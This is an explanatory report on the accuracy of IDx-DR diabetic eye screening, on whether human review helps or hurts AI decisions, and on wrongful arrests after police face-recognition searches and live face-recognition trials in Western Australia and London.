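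The first reason is better, but it depends on a later test finding what an earlier one missed. In a separate study, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, and 23 of them got the same result whenever the photographs were usable. This consistency means that repeating the test next week would probably not help someone it had missed. For a later test to help, the disease has to become easier to see within the year, before it does much harm, and the patient has to come back.

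### What happens to 1,000 patients

The FDA based its decision on a pivotal trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. After clinic staff obtained a result from the software, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's result. The company was among the authors' affiliations, but other people set the standard for judging the software, using better images.

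Among the 819 participants with both results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. After adjusting for this, they reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

The extra recruitment also raised the share of participants with the disease to about 24%. Among the 500 recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19%) had it. The table applies the trial's accuracy to 1,000 patients with usable photographs, at that rate (rounded to 20%) and at two lower rates.

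| Patients with the disease | Correct referrals | False referrals | Missed cases | Share of referrals that are right | Disease among those told to return in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 174 | 74 | 26 | 70% | 1 in 29 |
| 100 (10%) | 87 | 84 | 13 | 51% | 1 in 65 |
| 50 (5%) | 44 | 88 | 6 | 33% | 1 in 136 |

A false referral sends a patient to a specialist, a visit that guidelines recommend once a year anyway, so the harm to each patient is small even at the lowest base rate, where two-thirds of referrals are wrong. Missed cases matter more, but most of those in the trial were milder. The graded photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 participants, and the software missed one of them. Including the thickness scans raised the total to 51, of whom the software missed four.

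The table leaves out patients with no result. In the trial, 33 of 852 people (4%) had unusable photographs, and ten of the 33 had the disease. The share can be much higher in ordinary clinics. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, 209 of 1,350 patients (15%) had images of insufficient quality. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists an American programme using IDx-DR in which 35% of patients had no result. At that rate, 350 of 1,000 patients would need a repeat test or a referral because they had no result, while about 160 would have a positive result.

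In the real-life study, two retina specialists also read the photographs of all 795 patients whom the software had cleared, and they agreed with the result every time. This is reassuring about disease visible in the photographs, but the specialists had the same images as the software, so they would also have missed disease outside the frame or swelling visible only on a thickness scan.

### Who gets tested, and who sees a specialist

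Many patients would not be tested without the software. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to a test with the software at their diabetes clinic or to a referral for an eye examination, with a scripted explanation of why it mattered. All 81 people in the first group had the test, while 18 of the 82 in the second (22%) had an eye examination within six months.

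The gain among adults in ordinary care looks smaller. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, compared primary-care clinics at Johns Hopkins before and after some of them adopted the software. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients with a yearly eye test rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at the clinics that adopted it and stayed at about 40% at the others. After adjustment for patient differences, the share rose 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics with the software. However, the software was not assigned to clinics at random, and the pandemic began between the two years compared.

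A positive result doesn't help a patient who never sees the specialist. In the trial by Wolf and colleagues, 25 young people tested positive. Within six months, 16 of them (64%) had seen a specialist, while the flag had led to no review for the other nine. The researchers compare the 64% with 22% in the control group, but that 22% is the same 18 people as before, none of whom had received a positive result. The comparison mostly shows that people are more likely to go when told something is wrong.

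Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend an appointment after AI-assisted screening as after the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate the certainty of this evidence as low. Some programmes also phoned patients to book the appointment or sent text reminders, and in two studies the comparison group was referred without any test result, so the pooled figure can't show how much of the improvement came from the software.

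A randomised trial in Rwanda, which Leigh and colleagues include, isolates the effect of giving patients their results immediately. A different program selected 275 patients for referral. Half learned the result at once, while the others heard three to five days later, after a person had graded their images. In the first group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the second, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The software's advantage here was speed, so a human grader who could give results immediately might have achieved similar attendance.

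Attendance is also hard to measure. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* reports on 279 patients with positive results. A telephone survey found that 69.2% had seen an ophthalmologist within 90 days, but only 35.5% had gone to the university's own eye institute. A hospital that relied on its own records would have missed about half of the patients who attended.

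More recent work has focused on who benefits. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes 3,745 patients with diabetes who came to its eye institute. Of the 393 referred by the software, 64.9% were African American, compared with 44.4% of those referred by a primary-care doctor. Part of that gap may reflect where the software was used, since the clinics that adopted it in the study by Huang and colleagues already had more Black patients than the others. The 2026 sample also includes only people who attended, so the two percentages don't measure what proportion of referred patients attended. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* is the protocol for a trial at American community health centres, where patients often lack insurance or transport.

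The figures so far suggest that a clinic may gain more from getting referred patients to attend their appointments than from better software. The software misses 26 of the 200 patients with the disease in the first row of the table and correctly refers the other 174. If 64% of those 174 attend, another 63 never reach a specialist. The 64% comes from a small group of young people, but at the Rwandan attendance rate, 84 would never reach one.

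### When a reviewer makes the result worse

The Rwandan trial suggests that fewer patients might reach a specialist if, as a safeguard, a doctor had to check every result before the patient heard it. With an immediate result and 51.5% attendance, about 90 of the 200 patients would reach one. If a perfect human reader found all 200 but took several days, and attendance fell to 39.6%, only 79 would. These estimates combine figures from different programs and countries, so they illustrate the risk of slow review but are not a forecast.

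A reviewer can also lower accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and compared people working with an AI against the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better.

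Software may well detect diabetic eye disease better than doctors do. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, by the same grading scale as the trial. If a doctor who finds 73% of cases could veto the software's referrals, and her errors were unrelated to the software's, the correct referrals in the first row of the table would fall from 174 to 127. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because disease that is obvious to the software is often obvious to a doctor too. The detection rates for doctors and software also come from different groups of patients. Johns Hopkins Medicine notes that Abràmoff is an investor in and director of Digital Diagnostics.

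Later syntheses report mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. The losses were in decision tasks, while people who created content with an AI tended to gain. The meta-analysis team has since built a pipeline of AI agents that searches for new experiments and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

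Only the second figure bears on human review, and it rests on just 171 of the 1,955 results because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments. The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, which excludes programs like IDx-DR. Its researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the pipeline. In both analyses, the researchers picked the better performer after seeing the scores, but a clinic has to choose beforehand. Without a local comparison, it may not know whether its doctors or its software read retinas better.

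This evidence is a good reason not to require a doctor's signature on every retinal result regardless of the doctor's skill, but a weaker reason to abandon reviews that add new evidence, such as a specialist's examination. In an exploratory analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. IDx-DR screening already divides the work this way for patients with positive results.

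A clinic could have a reader check the negative results and let her add referrals but not cancel them. This could not lower sensitivity, but she would have to read about 750 sets of photographs to find at most 26 missed cases. It would be better to give patients their results while she does this.

### What the software leaves out

A doctor who looks at a retina may notice signs of diseases other than retinopathy. In the pivotal trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with deposits or pigment changes that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 participants may have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. The software's labelling states that it detects no other disease, but a patient who hears "negative" may still think her eyes are healthy.

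Whether this justifies a human reader depends on whether the patient would otherwise have seen a specialist. A patient who is screened by the software instead of visiting a specialist that year misses the check for glaucoma, while one who would have had no examination loses nothing unless a negative result discourages her from going later.

The patients may also differ from those on whom the company tested the software. The FDA authorised it for adults aged 22 and over. Wolf and colleagues studied a younger group, in which its specificity was about 79%. Their figures imply that 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms when judged against a retina specialist's reading of the photographs. Young retinas often have a shiny inner surface, which the software can mistake for fatty deposits.

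A clinic with no human readers could be slow to notice a change like this. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the loss of continual feedback as a drawback of removing the clinician from the process. Specialists can tell the clinic about false referrals, but missed cases produce no such reports. To find missed cases, somebody has to examine patients who tested negative, which a clinic can do without delaying anyone's result. At a base rate of 20%, thorough examinations of 300 such patients would find about ten with the disease if the software were as accurate as in the trial, and about 19 if its sensitivity had fallen to 75%.

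*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes LumineticsGo, a version for a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina. The 2018 accuracy figures don't automatically apply to this version, and the company funded a separate study of it at eight primary-care sites.

Liability is another common reason for keeping a doctor in charge. The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. This gives doctors less reason to order extra tests out of legal caution, as some radiologists did in the aneurysm study. It may not help a patient whose positive result nobody followed up, because the software's result was right.

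Patients also need a way to contest a result. After a positive result, the specialist's examination already serves as an appeal. A patient with a negative result usually has no symptoms and so no reason to object, and the software's yes-or-no answer gives her no finding to dispute. But a patient wrongly cleared by a human reader is in much the same position. Both need to be able to see a specialist without a positive result, and to know that the test looked for only one disease.

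## Police face searches: the arrests of Robert Dillon and Alain Osorio

A name from a police face search, like a positive result from the diabetic eye software, should lead to an independent check. Police arrested Robert Dillon over a crime in Florida and Alain Osorio over one in Kentucky after checks that consisted mainly of a person deciding that two faces looked alike. Each man lived hundreds of miles from the crime he was arrested over.

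### From a camera still to a warrant

An investigator starts with a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It compares this template with those of all the images in a database, often driving-licence photographs and mugshots, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then produces a ranked list of candidates, which can contain dozens or even hundreds of faces, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the current version of Dillon's lawsuit, in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents him.

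The investigator may then put one candidate's photograph in a line-up with photographs of fillers, people known to be innocent. If a witness picks the candidate, the investigator can cite both the search and the witness in a sworn application for an arrest warrant. A judge should sign the warrant only if the application shows probable cause, the evidence that United States law requires before an arrest.

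A one-to-many search ranks faces by similarity, so somebody comes first even when the culprit is not in the database. In that case every name on the list is wrong. Police can set a threshold to exclude weak matches, but in a large database some innocent people will still score above it.

Many systems display the similarity score as a percentage, so it is easy to mistake for the probability that the candidate is the culprit. A score of 93% measures only how similar two templates are. It does not reflect how many faces the software compared or how likely the culprit was to be among them.

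Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes the sworn statement of a former security officer at a casino in Reno, Nevada, where a live-alert system compared visitors' faces with those of people the casino had barred. He said he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, sometimes for people who looked nothing alike. He thought about half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director put the figure at around 10%.

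### Forty false matches

Suppose a database holds 40 million images, and the software wrongly matches photographs of different people once in every million comparisons. That false-match rate would be excellent at a passport gate, where the software compares one pair of faces. But a police search of the whole database involves 40 million comparisons, so it should produce about 40 false matches. If the culprit is in the database, the search may also return one correct match.

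A database of this size is realistic. Florida's FACES system, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across the state, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. That is more than Florida's population, so some people probably appear several times, and 40 false matches might involve fewer than 40 people.

Police can reduce false matches by setting a stricter threshold. The table assumes that the software finds 80% of the culprits who are in the database.

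| Assumed false-match rate per comparison | False matches expected per search | Share of names that are right if half of the culprits are in the database | Share that are right if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 40 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 40 million | 1 | 29% | 7% |
| 1 in 400 million | 0.1 | 80% | 44% |

In the middle row, 1,000 searches for culprits, half of whom are in the database, return 400 correct names and about 1,000 wrong ones. In practice, a stricter threshold would also miss more culprits, and a blurred probe image would make the results worse. But the first name on a list is more likely to be right than the others, because a true match usually scores higher than a lookalike.

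The last two columns differ only in the base rate, which for a face search is the share of culprits who are in the database. A hospital can measure how many of its patients have a disease, but police cannot easily measure how many unidentified culprits are in their database. Even with excellent software, then, an investigator cannot work out how likely a name is to be right.

### Robert Dillon

The court has not yet tested Dillon's allegations about his arrest. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police responded to a report that a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer watched the security footage the next morning and photographed the screen with his phone. Dillon alleges that police used these photographs for the search instead of the video file, and that the photographs showed a low-resolution face,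 partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed the result to the investigating officer on 15 December. The officer noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to Dillon, the sergeant did not mention the low image quality, how many other candidates the software returned, or their scores, so it is unclear whether Dillon came first on the list. It is also unclear which software the sergeant used. The original version of the lawsuit, ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), named FACES, but the amended version does not specify the software and no longer names the Pinellas County sheriff as a defendant.

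Dillon was a commercial crabber who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from the restaurant. The officer phoned him on the day the result arrived. Dillon recalls saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a distinctive scar running from his hairline to his nose. He says the officer replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man in the footage.

On 10 January 2024, police showed the restaurant's manager six photographs. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, an analyst checked automatic licence-plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles. The readers had recorded neither vehicle in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

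The investigation then stopped until 31 July, when the officer applied for a warrant. Dillon alleges that the application left out the plate records, the phone call, how far away he lived and the manager's earlier statement that the suspect was a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August, and Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October. By then his lawyer had given them evidence that Dillon was at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has declined to comment because of the lawsuit.

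The plate records are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the readers do not cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in somebody else's car. If the readers had a 50% chance of recording a visit by him, the lack of a record would halve the odds that he was the culprit.

The distance should have counted for more. Suppose that 10% of a restaurant's regular customers live outside the county, compared with 95% of the people in a statewide database. Dillon's address would then divide the odds that he was the culprit by 9.5. Even if the officer had initially put the chance of Dillon's guilt at 50%, these two facts together would have reduced it to about 5%. The figures are invented, but the officer had both facts for more than six months before he applied for the warrant.

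Police could also have looked for evidence unrelated to the suspect's face. The suspect collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through an app or online. Dillon alleges that police never asked McDonald's for its order and payment records, or checked older footage for a regular customer's previous visits. They also never obtained the location of Dillon's phone, which could have shown where he was that night. The payment records might have been more useful, because they could have identified the man who placed the order.

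### Why the line-up added so little

The warrant application presented the manager's choice as a second piece of evidence that agreed with the software's match. But the software had picked the candidate from a large database because his face resembled the culprit's. Police normally choose fillers who look like the candidate, so the fillers will usually resemble the culprit less than the candidate does. A witness who remembers the culprit well will therefore tend to pick the candidate even if he is innocent.

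Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when his photograph is in the line-up. If police suspect an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his face, such as an anonymous tip, witnesses might pick him 10% of the time. A witness picking the suspect would then multiply the odds of his guilt by six. If the software selected the innocent man because he looked like the culprit, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time, and a pick would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

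The independence condition from the first section fails here because the software has selected a lookalike for the witness to judge. On the same invented figures, the odds would fall by only a third if she didn't pick the man, so neither answer would help police much.

The manager had told police that she had seen the suspect in the restaurant several times, which should make her identification more reliable than that of someone who saw him once. But a regular customer was very unlikely to live 300 miles away, and if she was wrong about having seen him several times, she did not know his face as well as she thought.

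The line-up had other weaknesses. It took place more than two months after the incident. A different officer ran it and showed the manager the photographs one at a time, then all six together. Seeing them together makes it easier to compare them and choose whoever looks most like the culprit. Dillon alleges that nobody showed the girl any photographs.

If the fillers had looked as much like the man in the footage as Dillon did, a witness would have been less likely to pick Dillon on resemblance alone. A witness's description can also help if she gives it before the search, because she cannot have based it on the software's candidate. If the girl had described the man's face that night, police could have checked whether she mentioned a scar.

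### The sheriff's reply

After Dillon sued, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office replied that "facial recognition results are never 'matches'". It said officers must establish probable cause by independent means, and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to base it solely on a photograph from a search. Its training materials already described FACES as only an investigative tool.

The reply correctly describes what a search result is, but it does not settle whether the manager's identification counted as the independent means. The officer may have thought it did. His department's policy called search results "strictly investigative leads" and required police to determine identity themselves. Dillon alleges that the policy did not explain how to do this, so an officer could hold a line-up and believe he had followed the rule.

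Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. But if the investigating officer's notes are accurate, Waters's own sergeant had described the result as a 93% match. The Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged solely to the local prosecutors, the State Attorney's Office.

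At least five people handled the case after the software produced Dillon's name: the sergeant, the investigating officer, the manager, a prosecutor and a judge. If Dillon's account is right, the officer left the distance and the plate records out of the application, so neither the judge nor anyone else reviewing only that application could have weighed them.

### When a person compares the faces

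Before police contact a witness, a trained examiner can compare the probe image with the candidate's photograph. The ACLU puts the average error rate of professional examiners on simulated searches at about 30%, but cites no study. If that figure is right and examiners err equally often on correct and incorrect candidates, they would confirm 280 of the 400 correct names in the middle row of the table and 300 of the 1,000 wrong ones. The share of correct names would rise from 29% to 48%, which is still far too low for an arrest.

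An examiner who knows the software's score may also defer to it, as many radiologists did. To prevent this, police could withhold the software's result from the person who compares the faces. She could first write down what she sees in the probe image, such as the shape of the ears and any scars. She would then receive several photographs in random order, without scores, names or criminal records, and could answer that none of them shows the culprit. Police could also give her some sets showing only people they know to be innocent, so that she does not assume the culprit must be there.

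The criminal records matter as well as the score, because an examiner who reads that a candidate has a record may find the faces more alike than she otherwise would. The ACLU alleges that in a 2015 Jacksonville case, an analyst sent officers Willie Allen Lynch's photograph and criminal history and told them he was the likely offender, although the software had reported low confidence in the match. Lynch maintained that the match was false.

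Even if the examiner doesn't see the score or the criminal record, she still has to judge faces that the software selected for their similarity, often from a poor image, so she will probably make some of the same mistakes as the software.

The Reno case shows that a review can be much better when it uses new material. A police officer arrested Jason Killinger because the casino's system had matched him with a man the casino had barred. Killinger's driving licence identified him as someone else, but the officer suggested that an employee at the state's licensing department might have been involved in a conspiracy. A detective later watched body-camera footage of the barred man and saw that he and Killinger were different people. According to Biometric Update, she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

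The detective knew about the match and still rejected it, so matches do not always need to be hidden from reviewers. The arresting officer also had evidence against the match in his hand, but he appears to have explained it away, which is closer to misplaced deference than to a failure to look.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

Wrongful arrests can happen even when the image is clear. On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash an allegedly fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driving licence looked fake and refused, so he left without the money. Security cameras recorded a clear view of his face, according to a detailed account of the court's ruling in Diario Judicial, a Spanish-language legal news site.

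Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the footage through face recognition software. It linked the face to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under a different name. For reasons that are not on record, Kilmer concluded that the profile belonged to Osorio. Images in the court file suggest that Osorio and the suspect had little in common except that both were Black men with facial hair. Their heads, haircuts, features and skin tones differed.

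In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools, compared it with the video and concluded that the two men matched, but he did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio, a Nebraska resident, in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the charges for good on 7 May, after he showed that he had been working in Nebraska when the man in the video presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024, but January 2025 fits better with the later steps in the case.

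Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked the court to rule in his favour on the written pleadings alone, before either side had gathered evidence. At this stage a judge must assume Osorio's factual claims are true, so the judge decides only whether those claims would amount to a violation of his rights.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused Kilmer's request on 6 November 2026. He held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A warrant normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest, but not if the officer knowingly or recklessly made false or misleading statements to obtain it and the rest of the application would not establish probable cause.

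Kilmer's application contained nothing else that connected Osorio to the bank; the rest described the crime. The Florence police department's policy treated face recognition as a source of leads that could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Meredith found that this policy had put Kilmer on notice that he could not rely on the software alone. Such a policy may therefore help a wrongly arrested person in court even when it has failed to prevent the arrest.

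Kilmer also relied on *Snyder v. United States*, in which an appeals court found that an officer's failure to verify information did not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith saw two differences. Nobody in *Snyder* had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and the unverified information came from an FBI file, which he considered materially different from an unverified AI result.

Kilmer's other defence was qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that Osorio had cited no earlier case that ruled out basing probable cause on face recognition alone. Meredith replied that earlier decisions prohibited officers from relying on untrustworthy evidence or obtaining arrests through recklessly false statements. He added that any reasonable officer would have recognised the violation even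 without those decisions.

To illustrate this, Meredith imagined a detective who walks down a street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank. He accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought that trusting it without question was little different in principle.

The comparison makes sense as a point about an officer's duty, but it misdescribes the evidence. The toy's answer leaves the odds of guilt unchanged, whereas a face search that reduces 40 million images to 41 eliminates nearly everyone. But up to 40 innocent people remain on the list, and the officer needs other evidence to tell them from the culprit.

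The ruling also does not ban all arrests after a face search. It rests on facts that Meredith had to assume: Kilmer had done nothing to corroborate the result, the two men looked plainly different, and the application hid the search from the judge who signed the warrant. Meredith noted that the evidence might later reveal more facts, in which case Kilmer could still receive immunity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

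In the Florida application, the officer in Dillon's case disclosed the search but gave a figure that made its result look more certain than it was. In the Kentucky application, Kilmer did not disclose the search at all. A judge needs to see the probe image, the number of candidates the search returned, and any evidence that points away from the suspect. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

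### Porcha Woodruff and Detroit's rules

A line-up can make a large difference in court even if it adds little information. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They had run petrol station video through face recognition software and then put an old photograph of her in a line-up, where the victim picked her. She spent ten hours in jail. Police later admitted that she was the wrong suspect.

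Woodruff sued the officer who prepared the warrant. In a brief described in the ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver*, the organisation argued that the flawed search had tainted the investigation and that police lacked probable cause. Judge Judith Levy dismissed the case on 5 August 2025. According to White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, Levy found the arrest troubling but concluded that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

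The two rulings do not directly contradict each other. Levy had a victim's identification and considered what Woodruff's lawyer had shown. Meredith had no witness identification to consider and had to accept Osorio's account, including the claim that Kilmer had misled the judge who issued the warrant. Dillon's case partly resembles both, because a witness picked him from a line-up and he alleges that the officer left out evidence in his favour. A Florida court does not have to follow either decision.

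Under these rulings, an officer who relies on a search alone may have to pay damages, but one who also puts the software's candidate in a line-up may not have to, even if the line-up only slightly raised the odds that the candidate is guilty. Detroit has tried to close this gap with its own rules.

Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because a witness picked that person from a photo line-up that resulted from one. According to the ACLU, Indiana also prohibits arrests based only on a search followed by a line-up. Detroit's rules followed Woodruff's arrest and that of Robert Williams, whom the city's police wrongly accused of shoplifting after a face search. In a law review article, Jones (2026) recounts that police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him overnight before showing him two images from the shop's security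 footage. The city paid him $300,000 in a 2024 settlement.

Detroit's rule is more useful than an instruction to treat results as leads, because it excludes a specific kind of confirmation. On the facts alleged, police following it could not have arrested Dillon, Osorio or Woodruff without more evidence. But it does not specify how much more evidence is enough, and an officer might satisfy it with something trivial, such as the suspect owning a similar jacket.

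The rule also sometimes leaves the real culprit free. When the software correctly identifies him and the victim recognises him, but police have no other evidence, they must keep investigating and may never find more. This is a serious drawback when the crime is violent. Police can reduce the risk by looking for phone, payment or travel records as soon as they have a name.

### The price of checking late

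Angela Lipps spent much longer in jail than Dillon, Osorio or Woodruff. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of stealing from banks, although she says she had never been to the state. Wendela reports in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that the search linked her social media photograph to a fake identity document used in the thefts, not to a confirmed image of the thief. A thief can put somebody else's photograph on a fake document, so even a correct match could have led police to the wrong person.

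Federal marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent nearly four months in jail in Tennessee and about two more in North Dakota, until her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges and she left jail on Christmas Eve. She claims in her lawsuit that by then she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

| Person | Check after the search and before the arrest | Time in jail | What showed that police had the wrong person |
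|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | A restaurant manager picked him from a line-up | One night | Evidence that he was at work |
| Alain Osorio | The detective said he had compared the mugshot with the video | 15 days | Evidence that he was working in Nebraska |
| Porcha Woodruff | The victim picked her from a line-up | 10 hours | Police admitted that she was the wrong suspect |
| Angela Lipps | No bank witness identified her, according to her lawsuit | Nearly six months | Bank records |

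In three of these cases, the prosecution ended because of a record of where the person had been. Such records do not depend on anyone's judgement of a face, and they existed before the arrest. Police had no obvious reason to hurry in Dillon's case, since more than eight months passed between the search and his arrest.

Investigators cannot always get these records quickly, because bank and phone records may require a court order. A suspect who learns of the investigation might also flee or destroy evidence. But police can often ask an employer where someone was, or ask the suspect for an alibi and check it. Dillon says that during the phone call in December 2023, he offered to cooperate.

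The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face search results. In more than half of them, a witness viewing a photo lineup picked the person the software had wrongly suggested. The same failure has therefore happened repeatedly, but the count includes only publicly known cases, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Some cases take years to become public. Police in St. Louis wrongly arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but the press didn't report it until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public in April 2026. The cases the ACLU names do not include Osorio's. Others may never become public, especially if an innocent person pleads guilty or cannot afford a lawyer.

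The number of searches is uncertain too. The ACLU of Florida says police run more than 8,000 searches a month on FACES alone, but many of these will not lead to an arrest, and some will help police find the right person. Estimating how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest would require police departments to record each search, whether an arrest followed and how the case ended.

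## Face checks on the street in Western Australia and the United States

Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the officer who suspected him. An officer who is face to face with someone can check a match at once by asking his name, reading his documents or looking for a scar. Police in Western Australia and London use face recognition in such encounters to find people on a list. Immigration officers in the United States use it to find out who someone is and whether they can deport him.

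### How the Western Australian trial worked

From 22 June to 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia set up cameras on or near marked vans and compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 100 deployments at 43 locations. The watchlist included people with outstanding warrants, suspects in serious offences, people under legal restrictions and missing persons. It started with around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

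Technically this is a one-to-many search, like the ones that led police to Dillon and Osorio, but police already know who each person on the list is and why they want him. If a court has issued an arrest warrant, the officer only has to establish that the man in front of her is the man named in it. In a search for an unknown suspect, police must still prove that he committed the crime, even if they have identified the face correctly. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, argues that the two uses therefore need different evidence.

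If no comparison scores above the threshold, the software blurs the face on the operator's screen and deletes the data. If one does, the software alerts police, who compare the two images and consider the score and conditions such as lighting. Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) requires both a trained operator and the officer who will approach the person to confirm an alert before police take any action. The officer may then speak to the person to confirm their identity.

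Under the Western Australia Police Force's rule, an alert "is not, by itself, grounds to arrest or exercise powers", and the force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) classes alerts as lines of enquiry. Even a correct alert may not justify an arrest. During the trial, police identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, and being on the register is not by itself a reason to arrest someone.

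### Errors per face and errors per alert

In the first three months, the cameras scanned 905,117 faces and raised 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to police figures in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. Police gave the error rate as about 0.0009%, which is the share of all scanned faces that were wrongly flagged. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.8%.

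An average passer-by who is not on the list has about a one in 113,000 chance of a false alert each time he walks past the van, so the first figure is useful to someone deciding whether to do so. An officer who sees an alert needs the second figure, the chance that the alert is wrong. About one alert in 26 pointed to the wrong person.

By the end of the trial, the system had checked 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong. The errors amounted to 0.00065% of faces and 3.1% of alerts. With so few errors, the share of alerts that are wrong could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 5.8% over a longer period.

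A positive predictive value of 97% is very high for a search in which only about one face in 4,900 led to a correct alert. The short list helps a lot. If it stayed at about 4,000 people, the software made about 5.5 billion comparisons during the trial and produced one false alert for every 614 million. At the same rate, searching a database of 40 million faces, like the one in the earlier example, would give a false match about once in every 15 searches.

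More figures come from London. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* covers the Metropolitan Police's deployments over the year to September 2025. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* covers a later six-month trial in Croydon, south London, with cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* covers a separate trial by British Transport Police at London railway stations from February to July 2026.

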